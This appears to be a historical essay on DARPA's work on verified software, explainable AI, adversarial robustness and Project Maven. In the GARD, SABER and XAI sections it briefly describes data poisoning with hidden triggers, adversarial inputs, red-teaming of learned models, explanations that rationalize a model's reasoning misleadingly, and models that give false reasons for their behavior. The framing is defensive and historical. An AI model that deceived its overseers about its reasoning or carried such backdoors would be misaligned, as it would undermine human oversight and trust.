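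In the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks. A team scored only if it reported an object's position to within five meters, and its number of reports was limited, so each false alarm wasted one. This gave teams a more direct reason than the desert races had to care about how confident their robots should be. The top two teams in the final each found 23 of the 40 objects, so DARPA gave the $2 million prize to the one that had scored its last point sooner.

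## Proving and repairing software for the military, 1970s to 2026

With driverless cars, DARPA paid for a new capability and civilian companies did most of the work to make it reliable. Computer security is the best evidence that the military can instead lead the work on reliability. From the early 1970s, the US military wanted more secure software than almost any commercial customer did, and it paid for research on proving programs correct when hardly anyone else would buy the results.

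### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Suppose people with different security clearances share a computer, and nobody's program should be able to copy secrets into a file that less trusted people can read. Files have levels from 0 (unclassified) to 3 (top secret). For each program, the computer stores the user's clearance, c, and the highest level of any file the program has read so far, h, which starts at 0. It enforces two rules:

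- A program may read a file of level f only if f ≤ c. After each read, the computer sets h to the larger of h and f.
- A program may write to a file of level f only if f ≥ h.

The property to prove is that a program never writes to a file with a lower level than something it has already read.

A tester could try some sequences of requests, but nobody can test every case, as David Parnas argued about missile defense software. Even if every sequence of 20 requests were safe, the 21st request could still cause a leak.

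A proof covers sequences of any length:

1. At the start the program has read nothing, so h is at least as high as the level of everything it has read.
2. If that is true before a request, it is still true afterward. A write or a refused request changes neither h nor the list of files read. A permitted read adds one file to the list, and h rises to that file's level if it was lower.
3. It is therefore true after any number of requests. Since the computer permits a write only if f ≥ h, the program can never write to a file below the level of something it has read.

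Suppose a programmer made a small mistake, so that the computer set h to f after every read. A program could read a top secret file, then an unclassified one, and then copy the secret into an unclassified file. Tests in which the program read only one file would miss this. The proof would fail at step 2, because h could now fall.

Proofs about real software are much longer, so researchers use theorem provers, programs that help construct a proof and check its steps.

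### Keeping secrets apart on shared computers

The demand for such proofs began with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once. The universities that developed it in the 1960s mostly worried about one program accidentally overwriting another. But at a 1967 conference, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, argued that the military had to treat programs as hostile and also stop them from reading each other's data (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

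In 1972 a panel told the Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year because no computer could safely hold information that some of its users were not cleared to see. Friendly attackers had succeeded every time they tried to get around a system's security. Major Roger Schell, who had commissioned the study, thought even a failed attack would prove little, since the attackers might only have lacked skill or imagination. He wanted a mathematical definition of security and a way to show that a computer met it.

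The Air Force paid for research on both. The panel adopted Schell's idea of putting all the security checks into a small core, the security kernel, so that mistakes in the rest of the software could not cause a leak. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation supplied the definition. Its main rules were "no read up" and "no write down", much like the two rules in the example above.

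Real computers did not fit the rules neatly. A program that manages printing has to handle documents of every level, so it needs an exemption from "no write down", and somebody has to prove that it does not abuse the exemption. Information can also leak through channels that the rules don't cover. Many computers prevent one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A hostile program with access to top secret files could open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An accomplice with no clearance could receive the message by repeatedly trying to write to the file and noting whether each attempt was blocked. Developers found that they could slow such leaks but not remove all of them.

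Government security agencies also supported a group at SRI, the institute that had built Shakey. Robert Boyer, a member of the group, created an influential theorem prover with J Strother Moore. SRI's main project was the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS), which had a 400-page specification. After seven years, the team suggested that the P might stand for "potentially" instead. The extent of the military's support is hard to know because researchers with NSA grants were not allowed to name the agency.

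### The Orange Book and its missing customers

The Pentagon then tried to get companies to pay for the work. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes a shift from funding research to evaluating commercial products. A new center inside the NSA would grade computers against published criteria, known as the Orange Book, which the Pentagon issued in final form in 1985. Companies would build secure products at their own expense in the hope of selling them, much as semiconductor firms had invested in the hope of military orders.

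The highest grade, A1, required a proof that the system's design was consistent with a mathematical model of security. It did not require a proof that the finished program followed the design, because that was too hard. With one of the leading tools, highly trained specialists could verify perhaps two to six lines of code per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

Boyer and Moore called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", since the program people ran might not match the design. Peter Neumann of SRI defended it, arguing that a proof about the code is worthless if the design is wrong and that finding flaws in designs would bring the quickest benefit.

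Few customers wanted A1 systems. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first to earn the grade, sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with the next grade down. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s on a security kernel for its VAX computers and tested it successfully with customers, but canceled the project because the company expected too few sales. Export controls would have made the kernel hard to sell even to NATO allies.

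Banks cared more about unauthorized changes to their data than about disclosure, and most civilian buyers were content with lower grades of assurance. The government was also an unreliable customer. Although the military funded research on assurance, it often asked for strong security in a call for bids and then waived the requirement, because evaluation took years and the approved products were expensive and out of date.

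Military involvement also hindered work on theorem provers. The NSA's center required developers to convert approved provers to run on Multics, an aging system, just as others were moving to individual workstations. The provers then became subject to export controls as auxiliary military equipment. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who had campaigned for the center, complained that the conversions used up everybody's energy without advancing the technology.

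MacKenzie and Pottinger found that by the mid-1990s proofs about designs were no more common than they had been a decade earlier, and the planned grade for proofs about code was never introduced. In a review titled *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, Clayton calls MacKenzie's book *Mechanizing Proof* an account of how program verification came "to promise so much and deliver so little".

Meanwhile, some civilian companies had their own reasons to pay for assurance. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor was found to make errors in division, and the recall cost about $475 million, according to Booz Allen's *The Math That Makes Technology Trustworthy*. Chip designers became more interested in proofs afterward. Airbus used a mathematical analysis tool to rule out certain errors in the flight control software of its A340 and A380 airliners, according to the same report. Companies do pay for assurance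 when they will bear the cost of an error themselves and cannot easily fix the product after selling it.

### HACMS and the helicopter

In 2012 DARPA started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS, under Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist. It relied heavily on seL4, a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. In 2009 researchers at NICTA, an Australian research center, had proved that the code did what its specification required, a kind of proof that the Orange Book had left out.

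*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof took about 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. That is roughly two lines of verified code per working day, no faster than specialists worked in the 1980s, although the 20 person-years include time spent building tools that others could reuse.

The HACMS engineers began with a small hobby quadcopter. Its software was a single large program, so an attacker who broke into any part of it could control the rest. The engineers divided the software into partitions and used verified components to keep the partitions apart. Later they put the same kind of software on Little Bird, an unmanned Boeing military helicopter.

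DARPA gave a team of professional attackers six weeks with the helicopter, and more access to its computers than a real enemy could expect. They started inside a partition that controlled less important equipment, such as the camera, but could not reach the flight controls. Fisher recalled that they failed to "disrupt the operation in any way", according to an account on the Lifeboat Foundation's website.

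By Schell's reasoning, a failed attack is weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing here because a proof explains why the attack should fail. But the seL4 proof depended on several assumptions:

- The specification described what people actually wanted the kernel to do.
- The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, worked correctly. (Later research largely removed this assumption for one type of processor.)
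- A few hundred lines of low-level code and the startup routine, which the proof did not cover, were correct.
- The hardware behaved as its manual described.

The proofs that partitions stay separate also did not cover leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program work out another's secrets from how long certain operations take. A proof that treats the processor as a perfect machine cannot rule out such leaks. A verified kernel also does not guarantee that the flight software running on it will steer well.

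Australia's civilian research budget paid for most of the original seL4 proof, so DARPA cannot take credit for it. But DARPA paid to put the kernel into a real military vehicle and have experts attack it, which probably would not have happened so soon without a military customer. According to the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, DARPA has since paid for tools to check incoming data, modernize old software, and make formal methods usable by ordinary engineers.

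### A prize for repairs

Most existing software has not been proven correct and won't be completely rewritten. In the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, DARPA and a health research agency, ARPA-H, offered prizes for AI systems that could find and repair security flaws in such software. Fixing failures was the main task in this contest, unlike in the desert races.

DARPA invited seven of the 42 teams to the final and announced $2 million for each (DARPA, 2024). *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final, in which the teams' systems worked for about 143 hours, without human help, on 53 tasks based on widely used open-source software. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one. The organizers planted flaws that resembled old ones but were mostly new, so that a language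 model could not recall the answer from its training data.

A team earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw and three to six for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking the program. Faster submissions earned more. The organizers tested each patch against the inputs that all the teams had found, so a patch that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

A team with half its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score on that task. This mild penalty encouraged teams to experiment, but a volunteer who maintains a program might stop reading reports if half of them were wrong.

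The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and patched 25%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, one of which the software's maintainers found at about the same time, and produced patches for 11, all in Java programs. They patched none of the six unplanted flaws in C programs, as DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows.

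DARPA put the average cost at about $152 for each successful task. A task could be finding a flaw, patching it, judging a warning or linking related results, and several teams could succeed at the same one. Running the systems cost $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found. That is still cheap for security research, but it excludes the cost of building the systems, as well as the prizes, which included $8.5 million for the top three teams.

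DARPA required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source so civilians could use them too. It offered further prizes for applying them to real programs. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The language models came from commercial companies, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for using them. DARPA set the goal and the test, as it had for the driverless races, but this time it rewarded work that most software companies and volunteers had neglected.

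### Proofs for 123 libraries

A proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, whereas a patch removes one. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

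The project started from existing fuzz tests in Google's OSS-Fuzz collection, which DARPA's challenge had also used. Fuzz tests feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. Each proof showed that a program would finish without a crash or memory error on all of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, rather than only on the inputs that had been tested.

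OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. People couldn't read them all and don't need to. As Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025), a small, trusted program checks every step, so if a language model invents a false proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Along the way Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

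The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), compared with 20 person-years for seL4. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's achievement, because its proofs establish less. The seL4 researchers proved that their kernel did everything in its specification. Anthropic's proofs establish only that the code doesn't crash, so a library that opened every photograph as a black rectangle could still pass. They also apply only to the parts of each library that the tests exercise, and to a simplified model of one type of computer. Even so, the proofs greatly increase the amount of ordinary software with any proof at all.

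Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their company sells help with those decisions, but the black rectangle suggests they are right.

This project weakens the case that only a military will pay for such assurance. Anthropic is a commercial company, and the proof checker it used, Rocq, grew out of public research in France. The company says it took on the work because AI has made flaws easy to find and exploit, which exposes civilians to the kind of determined attackers that worried the NSA in 1967. The military wanted this protection decades earlier, and its funding sustained American research, but the largest advance came when proofs became cheap to produce and the threat spread beyond the military.

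### Secure software that makes a wrong decision

In all these projects, reliability means protection against intruders, leaks, crashes and memory errors. If a military drone has a verified kernel and a verified library for reading pictures, an attacker who takes over the camera cannot reach the flight controls and a corrupted picture cannot crash the library, but the drone may still mistake an ambulance for a truck full of weapons.

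To prove that a drone's image-recognition model won't mistake an ambulance for a target, somebody would first have to define which pictures show an ambulance by the brightness and color of each pixel. Nobody knows how to write that definition, so engineers train the model on examples instead. Researchers can prove narrower properties, for instance that small changes to a particular picture will not change the model's answer. If the original answer was wrong, such a proof guarantees the same wrong answer for the changed pictures. Verified software can also prevent a drone from firing outside a certain area, whatever the model's answer, but this does not protect an ambulance inside the area.

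The military may have paid for security so early partly because a stolen secret or a hijacked helicopter hurts the military itself. Security was also the easier problem to state, with rules as short as "no read up," so mathematicians could start work on it in the 1970s.

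## The Explainable AI program and its successors, 2016 to 2026

Nobody can prove that a drone will recognize an ambulance, but a person who can see why the drone targeted a vehicle might notice in time that the vehicle is an ambulance. In August 2016 DARPA invited researchers to build learning systems that could explain their decisions. The solicitation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described a four-year program usually called XAI.

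DARPA had two kinds of users in mind, intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles. An analyst receives recommendations from software that searches large collections of video and other data, and has to decide which to investigate and which to put in a report. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the software may get worse as the world changes. An operator has to decide which missions to give a vehicle, including some that its designers never planned for. Both need to know when to rely on the machine, and an answer with only a confidence score is little help.

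Older AI systems were easier to explain. A person could read a STRIPS plan, and an expert system could list the rules it had applied. But DARPA judged them too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Systems that learned from data worked better, though people could not easily follow their reasoning. David Gunning, the program manager, told AFCEA that a black box might be fine for many commercial uses, but some military, government and medical users needed to know exactly how the AI had reached its answer.

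Work on the Explainable AI program began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes 11 teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. Five of the 11 worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

The program received $11.1 million in fiscal 2017, according to DARPA's budget document *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (February 2018). The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. The first three years therefore cost about $47 million, several times what DARPA paid out in prizes for driverless vehicles.

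### How the explanations worked

The teams tried several kinds of explanation. Suppose a neural network gives a 96% chance that an aerial picture contains a truck. One way to find out why is to have a second program cover parts of the picture, run the network again each time, and fit a simple formula to the results.

| Parts left visible | Network's output | Formula's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and road | 96% | 90% |
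| Road only | 50% | 56% |
| Vehicle only | 30% | 36% |
| Neither | 8% | 2% |

The program can highlight the parts of the picture that most influenced the output. Covering the road lowers the output by 66 points and covering the vehicle lowers it by 46, so the road would be the brightest area on the analyst's screen.

It can also show the analyst the formula, as a simpler stand-in for the network:

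estimated output = 2 + 34 × vehicle + 54 × road

"Vehicle" and "road" are 1 if that part is visible and 0 if it is covered. The 34 is the average effect of uncovering the vehicle, which adds 46 points when the road is visible and 22 when it isn't. The 54 is the same average for the road. The formula is six points off in every row because it has no term for how each part's effect depends on whether the other is visible.

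Both explanations show that the network relies more on the road than on the vehicle. It gives an empty road a 50% chance of containing a truck. An analyst who knew this would double-check reports of trucks by roadsides and worry that the network had missed trucks parked in fields. But the formula applies only to this picture, and the network may behave differently on the next one.

Other teams explained a decision by showing similar cases. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a system that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images. Alongside its answer, it selected and showed images with and without the condition to teach a radiologist how it made the decision.

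Some systems explained their outputs in words. In an example from Gunning and Aha, a conventional system labels a picture as a cat with 93% confidence, while an explainable one adds that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws. Verbal explanations are the easiest to read but may be the least trustworthy. DARPA suggested training a second network to write the explanation without identifying the features the first network had used. It also invited methods that would "rationalize" a system's reasoning with a plausible story. Such a system could cite a truck's wheels and cargo bed to an analyst when the network had relied mostly on the road in the image.

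The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work DARPA had cited in its solicitation, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterward. DARPA had assumed an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, but its graph of the trade-off was "notional", not plotted from measurements. One of the program's own results also fits poorly with the assumption. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation method to check whether a network was relying on the right parts of a picture, which raised its accuracy at telling similar aircraft apart from 87.5% to 88.9%. This was still a deep network, so the result doesn't show that a simple model could do the same job. Rudin's argument is strongest for data in tables, such as medical or criminal records.

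### What the user studies found

DARPA required tests with users because an accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. The evaluation plan had users do the same task with full, partial, and no explanations, and with a conventional system that could not produce them. Researchers measured whether users liked the explanations, whether they could predict what the system would do next, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

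Matt Turek, who managed the program after Gunning, reported in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that about 12,700 people had taken part in the experiments. Researchers guided 1,900 of them. The other 10,800 worked unsupervised, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, so most of the participants were probably not analysts or soldiers.

Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. Turek doesn't say how large these effects were, so it is hard to say whether they would matter in practice.

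Explanations can increase an analyst's trust in a system and reduce total mistakes, yet lead the analyst to act on more wrong recommendations. Suppose that 80 of a system's 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, an analyst accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the analyst trusts the system more and accepts 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Total mistakes fall from 30 to 22, but the analyst acts on eight more wrong recommendations. That may be a good trade when the system recommends places to search, but a terrible one when it recommends targets to bomb.

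The study of collapsed lungs raises a similar problem. Radiologists who saw the examples could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition itself. The examples succeeded in making the system predictable, but a doctor also needs to know whether the answer is right.

The Berkeley team found that people trusted a self-driving car much more when they could give it advice as written rules than when it only explained itself. Turek reports that the advice also made the car safer. A soldier might reasonably care more about being able to correct a machine than about hearing its explanations.

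Some of the clearest benefits went to developers, although DARPA had designed the program for end users. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon built a tool for finding "poisoned" models, which have been tampered with to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than the best automated detectors alone. The Pentagon's operational testing office also took an interest in the program and described it on its website in May 2022, in DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), but that does not show that the office used the program's tools to approve a weapon.

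### Whether DARPA created the field

The program made the abbreviation XAI familiar, but DARPA's own solicitation is good evidence that the agency did not create the whole field. It cites a 1975 paper on reasoning in medicine, a 2006 paper called "Building explainable artificial intelligence systems", and a 2014 method for visualizing the layers of a neural network. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had published the best-known way of building simple stand-ins, which works much like the truck example, six months before DARPA's call.

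The military had paid for some of this earlier research too. The 2006 paper came from an Army-funded institute, and Ribeiro and colleagues thanked the Office of Naval Research and a research center that DARPA helped sponsor. So although the field existed before XAI, these methods aren't evidence that it would have existed without military money.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation also gave companies a reason to look for explainable models, independent of military demand. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call, and began to apply it in May 2018. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes certain important decisions about them by computer alone, such as whether to grant a loan. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a right to have each decision explained.

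The number of papers on explainability grew quickly in these years, but the growth doesn't show how much was due to DARPA and how much to the law or the spread of deep learning. Gunning and Aha themselves write that explainability research increased as people used opaque models more. DARPA probably sped up a field that was about to grow anyway.

The program's emphasis on testing explanations with users was more unusual. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that works mainly for the Pentagon, later found that explainable AI often isn't tested on people. Many researchers evidently took up the subject without adopting DARPA's most demanding requirement. Recruiting users is expensive, and a researcher can usually publish a new method without them.

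### Looking inside the model

DARPA's teams aimed to give analysts explanations, while other researchers in the same period aimed to work out what happens inside a neural network. Much of the latter work is now about language models, and people often call it mechanistic interpretability.

An explanation for a user has to be short, in familiar terms, and available before the user must decide. Its success depends on how well the user then does the task. Someone studying a model's internal workings wants to know which computations produce its behavior, even if the answer takes months to find and only specialists can follow it. A common test of such an answer is to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted.

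In 2024, for example, Anthropic's researchers identified millions of patterns of activity inside one of the company's Claude models, many of them matching recognizable concepts. When they strengthened the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge and described itself as the bridge. This showed that the pattern affected what the model wrote. A plausible written explanation, such as one that mentions fur and whiskers, cannot provide that kind of evidence about a network.

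The companies that build language models have a strong reason to want research into how the models work internally, because a model may give false reasons for its behavior, and a developer who relied on those reasons could miss a serious problem. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done much of this research, and the foundation Open Philanthropy has paid for some of it at universities and nonprofits. The research can produce a list of a million patterns inside a model, which is of little use to an analyst with 50 alerts to check in a morning.

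The military has funded some research on models' internal workings. In the XAI program, the company Charles River Analytics searched inside neural networks for representations of concepts that users would recognize. It then added and removed those concepts to measure their effect on the networks' decisions. This work resembles the research at AI companies, but its purpose was to write explanations for users. The networks also classified data or chose actions instead of writing text.

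In June 2026 DARPA published a general call for research on behalf of an office that shares its name with IPTO, the office that funded Shakey. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* describes a goal of providing "trustworthy, understandable AI to warfighters", so the stated beneficiary is still the soldier who uses the system. That goal could cover research on the internal workings of language models, but also almost any other work on explanation.

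### Limits around a learned system

Assured Autonomy, which DARPA called an outgrowth of XAI, looked for ways to guarantee that vehicles and other systems with learned parts would stay within stated limits. Such a guarantee does not necessarily require a system to explain itself. Existing methods of testing and proof worked only for systems that did not learn and that operated in well-understood surroundings. DARPA budgeted $15.7 million for the program in 2018 and $17.5 million in 2019, and requested $25.6 million for 2020.

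One approach is to surround the learned part with simpler software that people can verify. Suppose a neural network sets the speed of a truck that can slow down by 5 meters per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, the truck needs v²/10 meters to stop from a speed of v meters per second, or 40 meters from 20 meters per second. If the network selects that speed when the sensors detect only 30 meters of clear road, the monitoring software limits the truck to about 17 meters per second.

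Engineers can prove that this rule works without knowing how the network chooses a speed. But the proof assumes that the road is clear for 30 meters. If another neural network measures the clear distance and misses a person in a gray coat, the monitor may approve a speed too high for the vehicle to stop before hitting them. DARPA therefore also wanted monitors that would detect when a system's surroundings no longer resembled its training data.

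Boeing provided one of the program's test cases, an experimental system that used a camera and a neural network to keep an aircraft on the center line of a runway. Researchers from Boeing and the University of California searched a flight simulator for conditions that made the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft left the runway. They worked out the causes and retrained the network, which removed several of the failures. This kind of testing can find faults before they cause an accident, but it can also miss some.

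In 2018, XAI and Assured Autonomy together received 48% of the funding for their budget project, which covered part of DARPA's AI research. The 2020 request would have raised their combined funding from $33.1 million to $51.6 million but lowered their share to 32%, because DARPA planned to expand the project's other research faster.

### Inputs designed to deceive

In 2019 DARPA began a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Researchers had found that small, deliberate changes to an input could make a model give the wrong answer, and that tampering with training data could have similar effects. DARPA officials wrote that the field appeared "increasingly pessimistic", according to Nextgov's *The Pentagon Wants to Stop Enemies From 'Poisoning' AI* (2019). According to MeriTalk, the program aimed to develop a theory of how to make learning systems defensible, defenses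 based on that theory, and realistic scenarios for testing them.

A guarantee is easy to work out for a very simple detector. Suppose a detector reports a truck whenever a weighted sum of three measurements is above zero. The weights are 4, −3 and 1, and for one picture the sum is 2.4. If an attacker can change each measurement by at most 0.2, the sum can fall by at most

0.2 × (4 + 3 + 1) = 1.6

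The sum stays above zero, so no attack within that limit can hide the truck. If the attacker can change each measurement by 0.4, the sum could fall by 3.2, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

A deep network repeats such sums through many layers, and the possible changes multiply. Researchers can still calculate a limit on these changes, but it is often so loose that it guarantees very little. An enemy can also do something the calculation doesn't allow for, such as covering the truck with a tarpaulin.

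GARD produced tools for testing a model and its defenses. DARPA had released some of them to the public by January 2022, as Miller's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (2022) reported. In March 2024 the agency was handing over technology from the program to protect military AI, according to Harper's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A handover means that another office has accepted the technology, but commanders may still field systems that nobody has tested with it.

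### Logic returns, and testers catch up

Some of DARPA's newer programs try to recover the readable logic of early AI without giving up machine learning. DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022) called for proposals for one such program. A later program, CLARA, accepted proposals until April 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that CLARA aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning and to produce open-source software. The same magazine's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists possible uses, including choosing a course of action, managing supplies, and treating patients with several illnesses at once.

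In such a system, a learned component might estimate which roads a convoy could use, and a logical component might then choose a route by explicit rules. An officer could check every step of the route planning, as with Shakey's plans. But the road estimates could still be wrong, so the logic makes only part of the system easier to trust. It is also too early to know whether CLARA's combination avoids the cost and brittleness that made DARPA give up on purely logical systems.

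In March 2025, DARPA opened SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to proposals. The program deals with AI that the military already uses or is about to use. DARPA wanted tools for red teams, groups of friendly attackers who try to defeat a system during realistic trials, and was particularly interested in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. SABER continues the tradition of the attacks on shared computers in the 1970s and on the Little Bird helicopter, but the attackers may now also try to fool or corrupt a learned model.

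In February 2026 BAE Systems had a $3.9 million contract under SABER. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the military lacks effective ways to evaluate the vulnerabilities of AI systems it has already deployed. GARD's tools had evidently not met this need. The Pentagon started its first large project to put deep learning into service in 2017, eight years before DARPA asked for red-team tools under SABER.

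## Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

That first large project was Project Maven. On April 26, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work set up a team to apply computer vision to drone video from the war against the Islamic State. In the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), Work told the team to organize the labeling of data, obtain algorithms and computing power, and add the results to existing military programs in 90-day sprints. He asked for monthly progress reports. He set no accuracy target and did not mention testing, although the Pentagon's director of operational testing was to receive a copy.

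The military had far more cameras than people to watch the video. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017) reported that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven, thought hiring another 1,000 analysts was not feasible. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the team, hoped software would let one analyst do the work of two or three.

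Cukor did not plan to invent the software. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he called commercial computer vision "stunning" and credited the progress to university researchers and $36 billion of private investment in the previous year. He also said AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon".

### From labeled video to a proposed target

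Maven started as a way to find objects in video and grew into a system for planning strikes. In outline, it works like this:

1. People go through frames of drone video, draw a box around each object and name it. Maven began with 38 classes of objects. The team had labeled 150,000 images by December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a copy of the Wikipedia article.
2. A neural network looks at a labeled frame and guesses where the objects are and what they are. The training software compares the guesses with the labels and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many times. A single algorithm might need 10,000 labeled images.
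3. The trained network examines new video and gives each possible object a score. If the score is above a threshold, a box appears on the analyst's screen. The analyst confirms or rejects the label.
4. The Maven Smart System, which came later, puts such detections on a map together with other data. These include radar, infrared images, cell phone locations and social media posts, according to Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*. By 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
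5. A user selects a target on the map. The software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, using factors such as distance, fuel and time. Once somebody has approved and ordered the strike, the user can watch the result on the same screen.

Before this, staff had copied targets by hand between eight or nine systems. Cukor recalls that they spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analyzing it.

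Language models can now summarize documents and answer questions in Maven. The first was Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over the terms of use.

The threshold in the third step matters a great deal. Suppose a day's video contains 100 trucks, and analysts try the same detector at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Trucks found | False alarms | Share of trucks found | Share of boxes that are right |
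|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 15 | 60% | 80% |
| Low | 80 | 120 | 80% | 40% |

Someone could call the detector "80% accurate" at either setting, but it misses 40 trucks at the high setting and 20 at the low one, where an analyst has to reject three of every five boxes. A published accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without both the percentage of trucks found and the percentage of boxes that are correct.

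### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google was one of the first suppliers. Its contract, reportedly worth about $9 million at first, was for software to pick out objects in drone video. Google had not announced the contract, but in early 2018 the details spread among its employees and then reached the public, as SDQuebec's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative* (2018) recounts. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. In June 2018 it told employees it would not renew the contract, and soon afterward it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

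The Google employees who protested had reason to doubt that Maven would remain a tool for reviewing video. Within a few years, Cukor had shifted much of the project's work and money from intelligence analysis to helping an Army corps choose artillery targets. But the protest changed who built Maven much more than what it could do. Palantir, a data analysis company, stepped in shortly after Google left and became the main partner. Google dropped its pledge about weapons in 2025 and has since agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

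Palantir was never the only supplier. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study that drew on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, counted at least 21 software and AI companies that had worked on the system. The contractor that managed them could add or drop a company quickly, and sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did better. Some companies began work before they had a contract, and others took part at a loss. Their motives included an interest in the technical problems and, probably, the hope of later orders.

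The later orders were large, at least for Palantir.

| Date | Commitment or request | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five-year Army contract to give thousands of users at five commands access to the Maven Smart System | $480 million |
| May 2025 | Higher ceiling for Palantir's Maven contract | More than $1 billion |
| Fiscal 2027 budget | Request to expand access to the system | More than $1.5 billion |
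| November 2026 | Purchase by Poland | $300 million |

Albon (2024) reported the first contract in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, and Vincent (2026) reported the budget request in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*. Adamowski (2026) reported the Polish contract in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, and Udinmwen (2026) gave its value in *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch*.

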